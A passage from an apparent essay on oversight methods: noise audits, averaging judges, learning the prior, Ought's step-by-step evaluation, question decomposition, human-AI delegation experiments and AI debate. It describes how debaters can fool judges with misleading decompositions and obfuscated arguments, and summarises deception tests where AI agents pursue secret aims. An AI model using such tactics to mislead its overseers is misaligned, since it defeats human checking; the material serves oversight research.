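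Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a reader has judged 100 research reports, of which 90 later proved sound. She could have been right 90% of the time by approving everything, so the useful figure is how many of the ten bad reports she caught. If she caught seven, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Even 100 cases with known outcomes therefore provide little evidence about how often she misses a bad report, which is the error that matters most.

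### Judging the same case again

Even when nobody knows the outcomes, an organisation can test whether an answer depends on who gives it, or when. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently and the organisation measures how much their answers vary. They compare this to looking at the back of a shooting target, where the holes show how widely the shots scattered even though the bullseye is not visible.

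At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% when setting a premium for the same customer. The median difference was 55%. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 fictional offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed by 3.8 years on average.

Some of the judges were harsher than others across all the cases, and this accounted for a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. They also disagreed about which offenders deserved more than their usual sentence, which accounted for another 2.4. Together these give

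√(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 years.

Correcting for each judge's general harshness would remove only half of the variance. The other half comes from how each judge responds to particular cases, which is harder to predict or correct.

One judge's answers can also vary from day to day. In another study that the book describes, software developers estimated the same tasks on two separate occasions, and their estimates differed by 71% on average. Variation of this kind puts a ceiling on accuracy. If a judge's ratings on two occasions have a correlation of q, and the random errors on the two occasions are independent, then

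correlation with the truth ≤ √q.

When q is 0.5, a single rating can correlate with the truth at no more than about 0.71, but q sets no minimum for that correlation. The experts who rated ears of corn in 1917 largely agreed with one another and still failed to predict the harvest. A reader who likes polished prose will still like it next month, so repeating the question will not reveal that she is judging the wrong thing.

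### Averaging several judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their answers cancels some of them out. Suppose that there are n judges, that each one's errors have the same variance, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The share of one judge's error variance that remains in the average is

r + (1 − r)/n.

This is the same calculation as for one rater's scores on several criteria, with judges in place of scores. Adding judges shrinks only the second term.

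| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

When r is 0.3, ten judges leave 37% of the variance, and no number of judges can reduce it below 30%. Three judges with unrelated errors do slightly better than these ten, so it is often more useful to find judges with different training, and to have them answer before they talk to one another, than to recruit more people like the first. Asking the same person twice helps less. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that an immediate second guess from the same person gave about a tenth of the benefit of a second person's guess. A second guess made three weeks later gave about a third.

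Averaging does nothing about a bias that all the judges share. The full error is

mean squared error = bias² + variance × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Suppose every judge rates reports 10 points too high on average, and each judge's errors vary around this with a standard deviation of 10 points. One judge is typically off by about 14 points. With r at 0.3, the average of ten judges is still typically off by nearly 12 points, mostly because of the shared bias.

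Judges who make the same mistake agree with one another, so the spread of their answers reflects only the part of the error they do not share. The usual way of estimating the uncertainty of an average treats the judges' errors as independent. With ten judges and a correlation r of 0.3 between their errors, it puts the variance of the average at 7% of one judge's variance, when the true figure is 37%. The typical error of the average is therefore about 2.3 times the estimated one, before adding any shared bias. Measuring r requires some cases with known answers.

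### Learning the prior

People often have plenty of feedback on old cases but none on new ones. A forecaster might have the answers to millions of past questions, but nobody can read them all. A neural network can learn from them, but it may pick up a pattern that fails on new questions. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposed searching for a written set of background beliefs that predicts the known cases well. People could then use it to judge new cases without having studied the old ones. The "prior" in the title is how plausible a set of beliefs seems before anyone looks at the data.

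*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Beth Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with an example about dog breeds. Every husky in a set of labelled photographs happens to be on snow. A network could learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. People who do not know the breeds would still find it more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

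The procedure uses their sense of plausibility in four steps:

1. A computer proposes a set of written instructions, Z.
2. People judge how plausible Z is, and how likely each known label would be if Z were true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so people need to give only a sample of them.
3. The computer searches for the Z with the highest score.
4. People use that Z to label a random sample of the new photographs, and another model learns from them to label the rest.

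If x is a photograph and y its known label, the score is

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

For example, suppose people give the wolf instruction a prior probability of 1 in 10 and the snow instruction 1 in 10,000. If both predict the known labels equally well, the wolf instruction remains 1,000 times more probable. But if the snow instruction gives each correct label a probability of 95% and the wolf instruction only 90%, that lead shrinks with every photograph and disappears after 128. People's sense of plausibility therefore decides between rival instructions only when they fit the old cases about equally well.

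The people who label the new photographs still cannot say how they see that a dog looks like a wolf. But they judge only one photograph at a time, using instructions that have already passed a test on known cases. That test serves as their track record, so they don't need years to build their own.

### Where written beliefs fall short

The method depends on putting what we learn from the data into a form people can use. Barnes points out that showing someone examples of a breed is probably much easier than explaining it in words, and that looking for describable features may not match unconscious pattern recognition. For example, the one-page instructions for sexing chicks left out the rare types.

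Barnes suggests adding diagrams, or replacing part of the text with a neural network whose parts have labels such as "detects dog ears". People could then let the network detect ears and fur. But a label can be wrong, and if a part labelled "husky" really detects snow, it will predict the known photographs just as well as one that detects huskies. People would have to notice the mistake from the network's structure, for instance by seeing that nothing that detects ears or fur feeds into the "husky" part.

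The background beliefs may also have to be enormous, because to compete with a network trained directly on the data, they must contain about as much as that network has learned. Christiano originally imagined something like a library, which AI systems would search and debate on a person's behalf. He later wrote that the beliefs would probably have to look a lot like the network's own weights (the numbers that determine what it does), and that finding a version people could reason with "seems really hard".

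Someone also has to judge whether the whole set of beliefs is plausible. *Notes on Learning the Prior* examines the problem that people can consider only a few statements at once. If 1,000 independent statements are each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. The statements in a real set would depend on one another, so the chance could be far higher, but calculating it requires knowing how they are related.

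Checking the statements in pairs is not enough, as the roll of a fair four-sided die shows. The statements "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" each have a probability of one half, and any two are both true with a probability of one quarter. All three are true only if the roll is 1, which also has a probability of one quarter. If the third statement is changed to "it is 2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could therefore use correct figures for every pair to support a false claim about the whole set.

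Even if the method worked, it would leave rare failures. In the comments on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that gives N answers in training and 10N afterwards, each with a 1 in 10N chance of being disastrous. The model has about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster in training and a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees good quality only on average. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes later said that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work", although the direction seemed right to her.

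### Combining uncertain answers about AI safety

Bowkis and colleagues examine a case where all these tests are hard to apply. AI agents research whether the next AI model is safe, and someone has to turn the results into a single probability that the model is scheming. Amplification and debate assume a person can answer each sub-question clearly and correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some of them, such as how relevant an experiment is.

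Nobody can safely build up a track record on the most important verdicts. In physics, bad judgements can last for decades until later experiments correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, its developer may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake.

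Asking more judges may not help much either. AI agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, so r in the averaging formula will be high. Human reviewers also share biases. Training an AI on their approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

The other part of the argument concerns the combination rule. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. A safety assessment instead has to combine probabilities whose errors are related. Take the ten papers that all rest on one unproven theory. Suppose that each finding is twice as likely if the model is not scheming, and that the starting odds are even. If the findings are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose the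 theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, that the findings do not test it, and that they mean nothing if it is wrong. The probability of scheming is then about

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%,

or a hundred times higher. More papers based on the same theory cannot bring it below 10%.

The shared assumption is known here, but often it will not be. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. An agent could simplify the combination by picking out a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its choice. Engineers sometimes draw networks showing which uncertainties depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, but they do not think any existing oversight scheme deals with the problem satisfactorily.

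Researchers need tasks with known answers to test whether the pieces of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds. In the first, non-experts judge something that specialists can judge reliably, and researchers treat the specialists' answers as correct. The second uses completed research projects that the AI system did not see in training. With either kind, researchers could compare people's verdicts on the whole with verdicts built up from the pieces. A good result would give the judges a track record, but on finished projects, and skill at one task may not carry over to another, as Kahneman and Klein's example of auditors shows.

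## Judges who see only one piece of the problem

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought compared verdicts on a whole text with verdicts built up from pieces. The test was small and used film reviews in place of research. For the verdicts built from pieces, judges saw only single steps of an argument, never the whole, and a fixed rule turned their answers into a verdict.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

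An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert could choose a true or false claim, but had to be at least 90% sure which it was. Either way, the expert then built a tree of evidence for it, with a few subclaims supporting the claim and short quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

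The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. These included judgements of two simpler versions of each tree, one with only the claim and one with the claim and quotations but no subclaims. Many people judged several steps of the same tree, so the isolation was imperfect, but Ought left out judgements from anyone who reported gaining extra context this way.

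Every step in a tree had to hold, so one weak step was enough to make the whole tree fail. To decide whether a step was weak, Ought compared a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates with a threshold. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at any threshold above that.

Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose true or false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Trees with subclaims did better, by an amount that depended on the percentile and threshold. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

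| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. Ought chose the settings in the first row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%, so those figures are probably too high. The procedure also accepted only 11 claims, 10 of which were true. Even if Ought had fixed the settings in advance, that result would be compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. The subclaims did not clearly help either, since the version with quotations alone, with settings chosen in the same way, reached 65% accuracy, 82% precision and 36% recall.

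The "truth" in this experiment was the verdict of an expert who had read the whole review. The experiment therefore mostly measures fidelity, although the holistic verdict came from the expert rather than the judges. The same expert wrote the claim and built the tree, and was told to choose claims that suited a tree of this size. Claims that people want to check in practice will often suit such a tree less well.

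### One sceptic among thirty-two

At the first percentile, the score for a step is practically the lowest estimate that any judge gave. Each tree with subclaims had about 32 judgements in all, so a single very low estimate could reject it. Suppose that each judge has a 3% chance of misreading a sound step and giving it a very low score, independently of the others. The chance that a sound tree survives is then

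0.97³² ≈ 0.38,

which is close to the recall that Ought found. Carelessness alone would reject true and false claims at the same rate, and the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims but only one of the 25 false ones, so the judges were probably detecting some real flaws too. But a rule this strict can reject a large share of good arguments even when nearly all the individual judgements are sensible.

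Ought found that averaging the judges' estimates would have let more false claims through. Averaging would have cancelled some random errors, but participants tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. Estimates for a single step also varied widely, so no setting made the procedure both lenient towards true claims and strict with false ones.

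Ought hoped to show in later work that deeper trees would be more accurate, and that people could use them to check claims about whole collections of books. Under the "all must hold" rule, depth makes heavy demands on the judges. If a tree has four steps and 42% of sound trees survive, each sound step survives about 80% of the time. A tree of depth five, with three subclaims under every claim, has

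1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps.

If each step passed 80% of the time, almost no sound tree of this size would pass. To keep recall at 42%, each step would have to pass 99.3% of the time. Deeper trees can therefore help only if the extra depth makes each step much easier to judge, or if a different rule combines the steps.

### What a quotation leaves out

One of the false claims was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Judges who saw only these words could reasonably picture teenagers. Someone reading the whole review learns that the activists are in their twenties (one has finished college, for instance) and that the critic calls them kids because they are immature.

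Judging a step in isolation loses nothing if the quotation contains everything in the review that bears on the claim. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole text, the condition is

P(S | q, t) = P(S | q).

In the cases that Ought describes, the right-hand side was above 0.6 and the left-hand side was below 0.1. The second expert could reply only with quotations of about 200 characters, but the relevant context was sometimes scattered across a 5,000-character review.

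A short reply may not be enough, as a rough calculation shows. Going from 60% to 10% means reducing the odds from 3:2 to 1:9, a factor of 13.5. Suppose the review contains many small clues to the activists' age, each of which independently reduces the odds by a factor of 1.5. A reader of the whole review needs seven of them to get below 10%. A judge whose short reply has room for one clue is still at 50%, and with two clues at 40%. This can happen even when the reply is honest and omits no decisive fact, because the evidence is spread across many small clues.

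The same problem affected true claims. In one review, the critic praises a film about a woman called Ruth without saying that it is good. He describes the racist she has to deal with at the nursing home where she works, the pickup truck that blows smoke at her in traffic, and the stranger in a bar who spoils the ending of her book. Hardly any sentence reveals what he thinks of the film, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly positive. An expert who has to support "the reviewer liked the film" with a few short quotations has nothing good to quote. When Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the procedure rejected twelve true claims, and indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of those rejections.

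Missing evidence is even harder to quote. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they look convincing, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see the gap but could not point it out, because the review contains no sentence denying that the excitement was about the politics. Ought examined nine false claims to find out why judges had wrongly accepted them, and in eight the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

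A fairly simple remedy for this last failure is to let the second expert write objections in their own words, which Ought had proposed but not yet tried. The review of Ruth's film is a harder case. A larger tree could include more of the paragraph, but at some point the judge would simply be reading the review.

### Handing work on

Work can also pass from one person to the next, so that each inherits what earlier people found. The same organisation tried this in a game called relay programming, in which members of a team each spend ten minutes on the same hard programming problem. One problem is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes. For comparison, the digits of 41,063,625, the cube of 345, can make three cubes, counting the number itself.

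If a programmer working alone would need five hours, a relay with ten-minute turns needs at least 30 turns. If each player spends four minutes reading the others' notes, it needs 50. The notes also get longer as the work goes on, and a player who needs the whole turn to understand them cannot add anything. Good notes keep the reading short by leaving things out, but their writer has to guess what the next person will not need. Teams did solve some problems, but measuring how much splitting the work hurt their performance would also require giving single programmers the same total time.

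In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to training an AI. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People could judge any step by comparing a summary with the text it came from, without reading the book. People who had read the books rated the final summaries out of 7. Of the best model's summaries, 5% scored 6, about the level of an average human summary, and another 15% scored 5. Many of the summaries read like lists of events.

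This was an early demonstration that people could train a model on a task without checking the whole of it, and today's models are far better at summarising. But the procedure has a limit that does not depend on the model. Suppose the third chapter of a detective story mentions that the gardener is left-handed, and this detail solves the murder in the thirtieth. Someone summarising the third chapter alone has no reason to keep the detail, and a judge who compares the summary with that chapter has no reason to object. Every step can meet the judges' standard while the final summary leaves out the solution. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages as context, which helps the story flow, but those summaries don't show which details will matter later.

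### Isolation can also remove bias

A judge who sees only one figure and its source can't be influenced by the research report's polished prose, which might sway all of the reader's answers. This partly makes up for the lost context. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic studied a version of this trade-off in language models in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023).

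"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compares several ways for a model to reason before it answers. In ordinary chain-of-thought, the model writes out its steps in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it writes sub-questions, answers each in a separate context where it cannot see the others, and then combines the answers. The paper calls reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. It tests this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the final answer changes. If a model gives the same answer whatever its reasoning contains, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer.

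Chain-of-thought reasoning was more accurate on average, while factored decomposition was more faithful. A model that sees its whole chain of thought can use context from every earlier step, but it can also settle on an answer early and write steps that lead to it. In factored decomposition, a model might have to answer "is the source reliable?" without seeing the main question, so it can't shape its reply to suit a conclusion, but it also doesn't know what the source has to be reliable for.

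The loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for oversight if people can check the sub-answers and the sub-answers actually determine the final answer. A correct answer with invented reasons gives the overseer little help with the next question. But faithful reasoning can still be wrong. Even when the final answer follows from the sub-answers, the overseer has to judge whether the sub-questions were the right ones.

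### When the sub-questions miss the point

In more recent experiments, an AI system writes the sub-questions and people answer some of them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence in its answer. The model split each question into about nine sub-questions, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People recruited online answered the roughly one in five sub-questions where its confidence was below 0.8, and could correct the model's answers to the rest. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

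The table compares the majority answer of people working without help, the result of this delegation, and the model's own answer. In the last three tests, people read a transcript and judge whether the AI assistant in it is behaving suspiciously.

| Test | Questions | People alone | Delegation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
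| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge) | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Hidden Agenda (a tutor with a secret aim) | 7 | 57% | 0% | 86% |
| SHADE-Arena (an agent with a secret task) | 6 | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Web of Lies (an assistant defending falsehoods) | 4 | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 30% | 38% |

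Delegation improved on people's unaided answers by 10, 25 and 18 percentage points in the first three tests, but these gains amount to two, four and two questions. The gain on long stories also does not show that people are good at small questions, because people answered only 0.5% of the sub-questions there and the result was exactly as accurate as the model alone.

The search questions are the best case for decomposition. Many chain several facts together, such as by asking for a politician who joined a council in the same year as some other event. Each fact can be looked up separately, and people answered nearly half of the sub-questions. The result beat both the people and the model, but 20 questions are too few to rely on.

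The paper's introduction lists the effect of delegation on the deception tests as zero points, but the full results show that accuracy itself fell to zero, from 57%, 17% and 100%. All 17 final answers were wrong. Random guessing between the two possible answers would produce 17 wrong answers in a row about once in 131,000 attempts, so the procedure must have failed in some systematic way. The final answers may not have addressed the question at all.

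After reading the sub-questions, Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini split up the subject of each conversation and left out the question people had to answer about it. In one conversation, an AI tutor tries to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model wrote ten sub-questions on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, but none asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another conversation, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 sub-questions were about spreadsheet columns and checking payments. The explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture, because Xu and colleagues did not rerun the test with sub-questions that kept the original question in view.

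The people in this experiment had more context than Ought's judges, since they could see the original question and every sub-question. But the interface prompted them only for answers to sub-questions, so someone who noticed the malicious link had no obvious place to report it. The model also passed them only 4% of its sub-questions on Hidden Agenda and 2% on SHADE-Arena, because its confidence in the rest was high. Across the three deception tests, the model's confidence in its overall answers didn't predict whether they were right, which makes confidence a poor way to decide what people should check.

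The model failed differently on the science questions. On some of them, it answered every sub-question with at least 90% confidence, passed none to people and still reached a wrong answer. In some logic puzzles, it translated each person's statement into symbols but wrote no sub-question for working out which combination of statements could be true. A list of sub-questions that lacks a necessary step can still look complete to the people answering them.

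Delegation produced eight more correct answers on the first three tests but 15 fewer on the others, lowering accuracy over all 122 questions from 35% to 30%. The people were not specialists, which probably matters most for the science questions. A better prompt for writing sub-questions might also avoid many of the losses, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this way of splitting than against splitting in general.

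### Keeping the question in view

Several of the same researchers tested a revised procedure in a much larger experiment, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, stated the overall objective before splitting a question and explained why each sub-question was relevant. If the answers were not yet sufficient, it could split the remaining parts further. The person then reviewed the combined answer. Three people answered each of 3,957 questions without help, and three others used this form of delegation. The most common answer was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it.

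The collapse on deception did not recur. On Liar's Bench, which asks whether an AI assistant's final message is deceptive, accuracy was 47% without help and 48% with delegation. On SHADE-Arena, it was about 61% without help and 72% with delegation. This fits the conjecture that the earlier sub-questions had strayed from the purpose, but the model, the questions and the interface had also changed. Shi and colleagues cannot confirm that they assigned people to the two conditions at random, so some of the differences may come from who was in each condition.

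The SHADE-Arena figures have a further weakness in both experiments, because the answer key counts a transcript as deceptive only if the agent succeeded in its secret task. If an agent tried to steal data and failed, its transcript counts as not deceptive, and a person who rightly calls its behaviour suspicious is marked wrong.

The gains on search questions did not recur either. On 240 questions from the same source, people answered 80% correctly alone and 77% with delegation. Both results can be correct, because Xu and colleagues used only the questions on which their model was least confident. But together they give little reason to expect delegation to help people look up facts in general.

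Delegation raised people's overall accuracy by two points, but it made them less useful as a check on Gemini, which matters more for oversight. When Gemini's own answer was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with delegation. When Gemini was right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points. Gemini was wrong on about 36 or 37 of every 100 questions, and people answered about 13 of these correctly on their own but only 8 with delegation. Among the questions Gemini had answered correctly, delegation helped people get about 7 more right.

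This is probably because most sub-questions came with answers. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures, the model had filled in 96% of them, and all of them in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its work. On a test about when law or medicine justifies treating groups differently, people's accuracy rose from 38% to 72%, the same as Gemini's.

One of the most extreme cases shows how this happened. People had to say which of two replies a user had preferred. The user was worried that writing for streaming audiences was changing the art. The first reply engaged with that worry, while the second began with general reassurance and then used the same paragraphs as the first. All three people working alone chose the first reply, as the user had. One of the model's sub-questions was which reply offered "more empathetic and detailed validation", with the second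 reply already filled in as the answer. All three people using delegation chose the second. Such a sub-question contains most of the model's verdict, although it looks like only a small step towards one.

In another case, people had to identify a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a certain Danish film producer. Gemini found the answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, when it answered the whole question. When it split the question up, it gave the three people different starting points. One began with the producer Ole Palsbo, born in 1909, counted forward 60 years and arrived at Thomas Vinterberg, born in 1969. The other two began with different producers and ended with two other wrong directors. Each sub-answer looked like a fact that someone could check, but only the combination of all the conditions could reveal that Palsbo was the wrong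 producer, and checking his birth year could not.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own verdict before showing them the model's, which would at least preserve the corrections they make without help. They also cite earlier fact-checking work by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its conclusion. With sub-questions, this would mean attaching the relevant passages but leaving the answers blank, so that people have the context to judge each piece themselves.

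## Decomposed arguments written to persuade

Most of the sub-questions so far came from people or AI systems that were trying to reach the right answer. Ought's experts did build evidence trees for false claims, but they could not learn from thousands of attempts which trees fooled the judges. A debater in training can, because it gets a reward each time it convinces the judge. It can therefore learn to split the question in ways that help it win. For example, it can deliberately leave out a branch, which the judge may overlook just as mechanics overlooked causes missing from a fault tree.

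### Physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI systems. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, two people who understood a physics problem debated it in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water.)

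At first the debaters wrote freely, and the dishonest one avoided questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. Even intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The team therefore required each side to support its position with two to four claims, totalling at most 250 characters, and let each side object to the other's claims. The next round was about a single disputed objection, and the judge decided the debate based on the last round.

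Such short claims were easy to make ambiguous. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the ice only replaces air below the waterline, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement has not changed. Each step is true on one reading, and the debater can switch readings depending on which step the opponent attacks.

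The team added cross-examination to stop this. The honest debater may question a copy of the opponent, saved when it made the claim. Because the copy was saved before the attack, it cannot choose its definition to avoid it. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", she attacks the claim that displacement increased. If several copies give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters approximated this by returning to an earlier round when an answer seemed to have changed. In the idealised theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems for which even checking a solution can take exponentially long.

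Another dishonest tactic was to break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims about the pieces. Judges cannot expose the deception by checking the claims one at a time. Later rules let a debater challenge whether the answers to the sub-questions support the conclusion.

The team ran most of these trials internally and changed the rules whenever it found a failure, so the trials are better evidence of how debates can go wrong than of how often they do.

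### One false step that nobody can find

Cross-examination works when the honest debater knows where the flaw is. In late 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported that a dishonest debater can often escape it by making an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion where both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither knows which one.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. If she picks one at random, her opponent splits that range in two, and she has to guess again.

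She can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof that the test works. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains an error. In this example, the judge might notice that one argument is much more suspicious than the other, so Barnes and Christiano do not expect the example to cause trouble in practice. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying, and those arguments looked like honest ones.

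Logic shows how to hide a flaw like this. To defend a false statement F, pick any statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claim:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

These two claims together imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of them is false, and identifying it requires knowing whether A is true. Barnes and Christiano show how to keep splitting the claims so that only one is ever false. After seven rounds there are 2⁷ = 128 claims, each with a 127 in 128 chance of being true. In ordinary language, the debater looks for subclaims that an honest person might make and that have about a 50% chance of being true even if the conclusion is wrong.

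Suppose that an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and that a judge who never makes mistakes checks ten at random.

| False steps among the 100 | Chance that ten checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 20 | 90% |

If one step in a 100-step argument is false, the judge would have to check 90 steps for a 90% chance of finding it. Checking ten steps and finding no error is also poor evidence that the argument is sound. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to have one flaw or none, the probability of a flaw falls only from 50% to 47%.

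Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument in debate if it is short enough to check, or if many steps would have to be false for its conclusion to be wrong. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind. An expert can be right to feel 90% confident without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify at every step, because her confidence may rest on years of experience with similar problems. The same experience might lead her to distrust an opponent's argument, but the judge would have to take her unexplained warning on trust.

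The debaters could write out their whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate human judges check every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be far too long to write, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Amplification has the same difficulty, because nobody can tell a bad tree of subquestions from a good one without expanding it.

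### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate between two AI systems. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into parts, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely the parts are to be true. The honest side only has to be suitably uncertain about where the flaw is, and does not have to find it.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the claim under debate.
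2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A rule works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If they differ from Bob's first estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she loses and Bob gains. If she said "about right", neither scores.
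5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Bob's estimate is compared with that verdict.

For example, suppose Bob puts a claim at 90% and Alice says this is too high. She splits the claim into two parts that must both be true, and Bob puts the probability of both at 64%. Alice gains the difference, 0.26, multiplied by that round's weight.

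Now suppose that Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to pick the false step, and would fail 99 times out of 100. Here he can put the conclusion at 0% and each step at 99%, which is consistent if exactly one step is false. If Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average she gets

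0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob thinks her answer is probable. If she can't gain anything in the later rounds, this reward is all she can earn, so she does best by giving true answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob always has a strategy whose probabilities Alice cannot usefully distinguish from the truth, and that it needs not too much more computing power than she has. However, their bound on his computing power grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the splits have to be small.

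### What stability demands

An honest Alice has the opposite problem. Suppose her claim is true and all 100 steps hold. Bob can still put the claim at 0% and each step at 99%, just as he did against the false argument. Whichever step Alice picks, his estimate is only one percentage point too low, so she gains just 0.01 times the weight of the round. To prevent this, small errors about the parts must not add up to a large error about the whole. The stability condition requires that if each part's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, then

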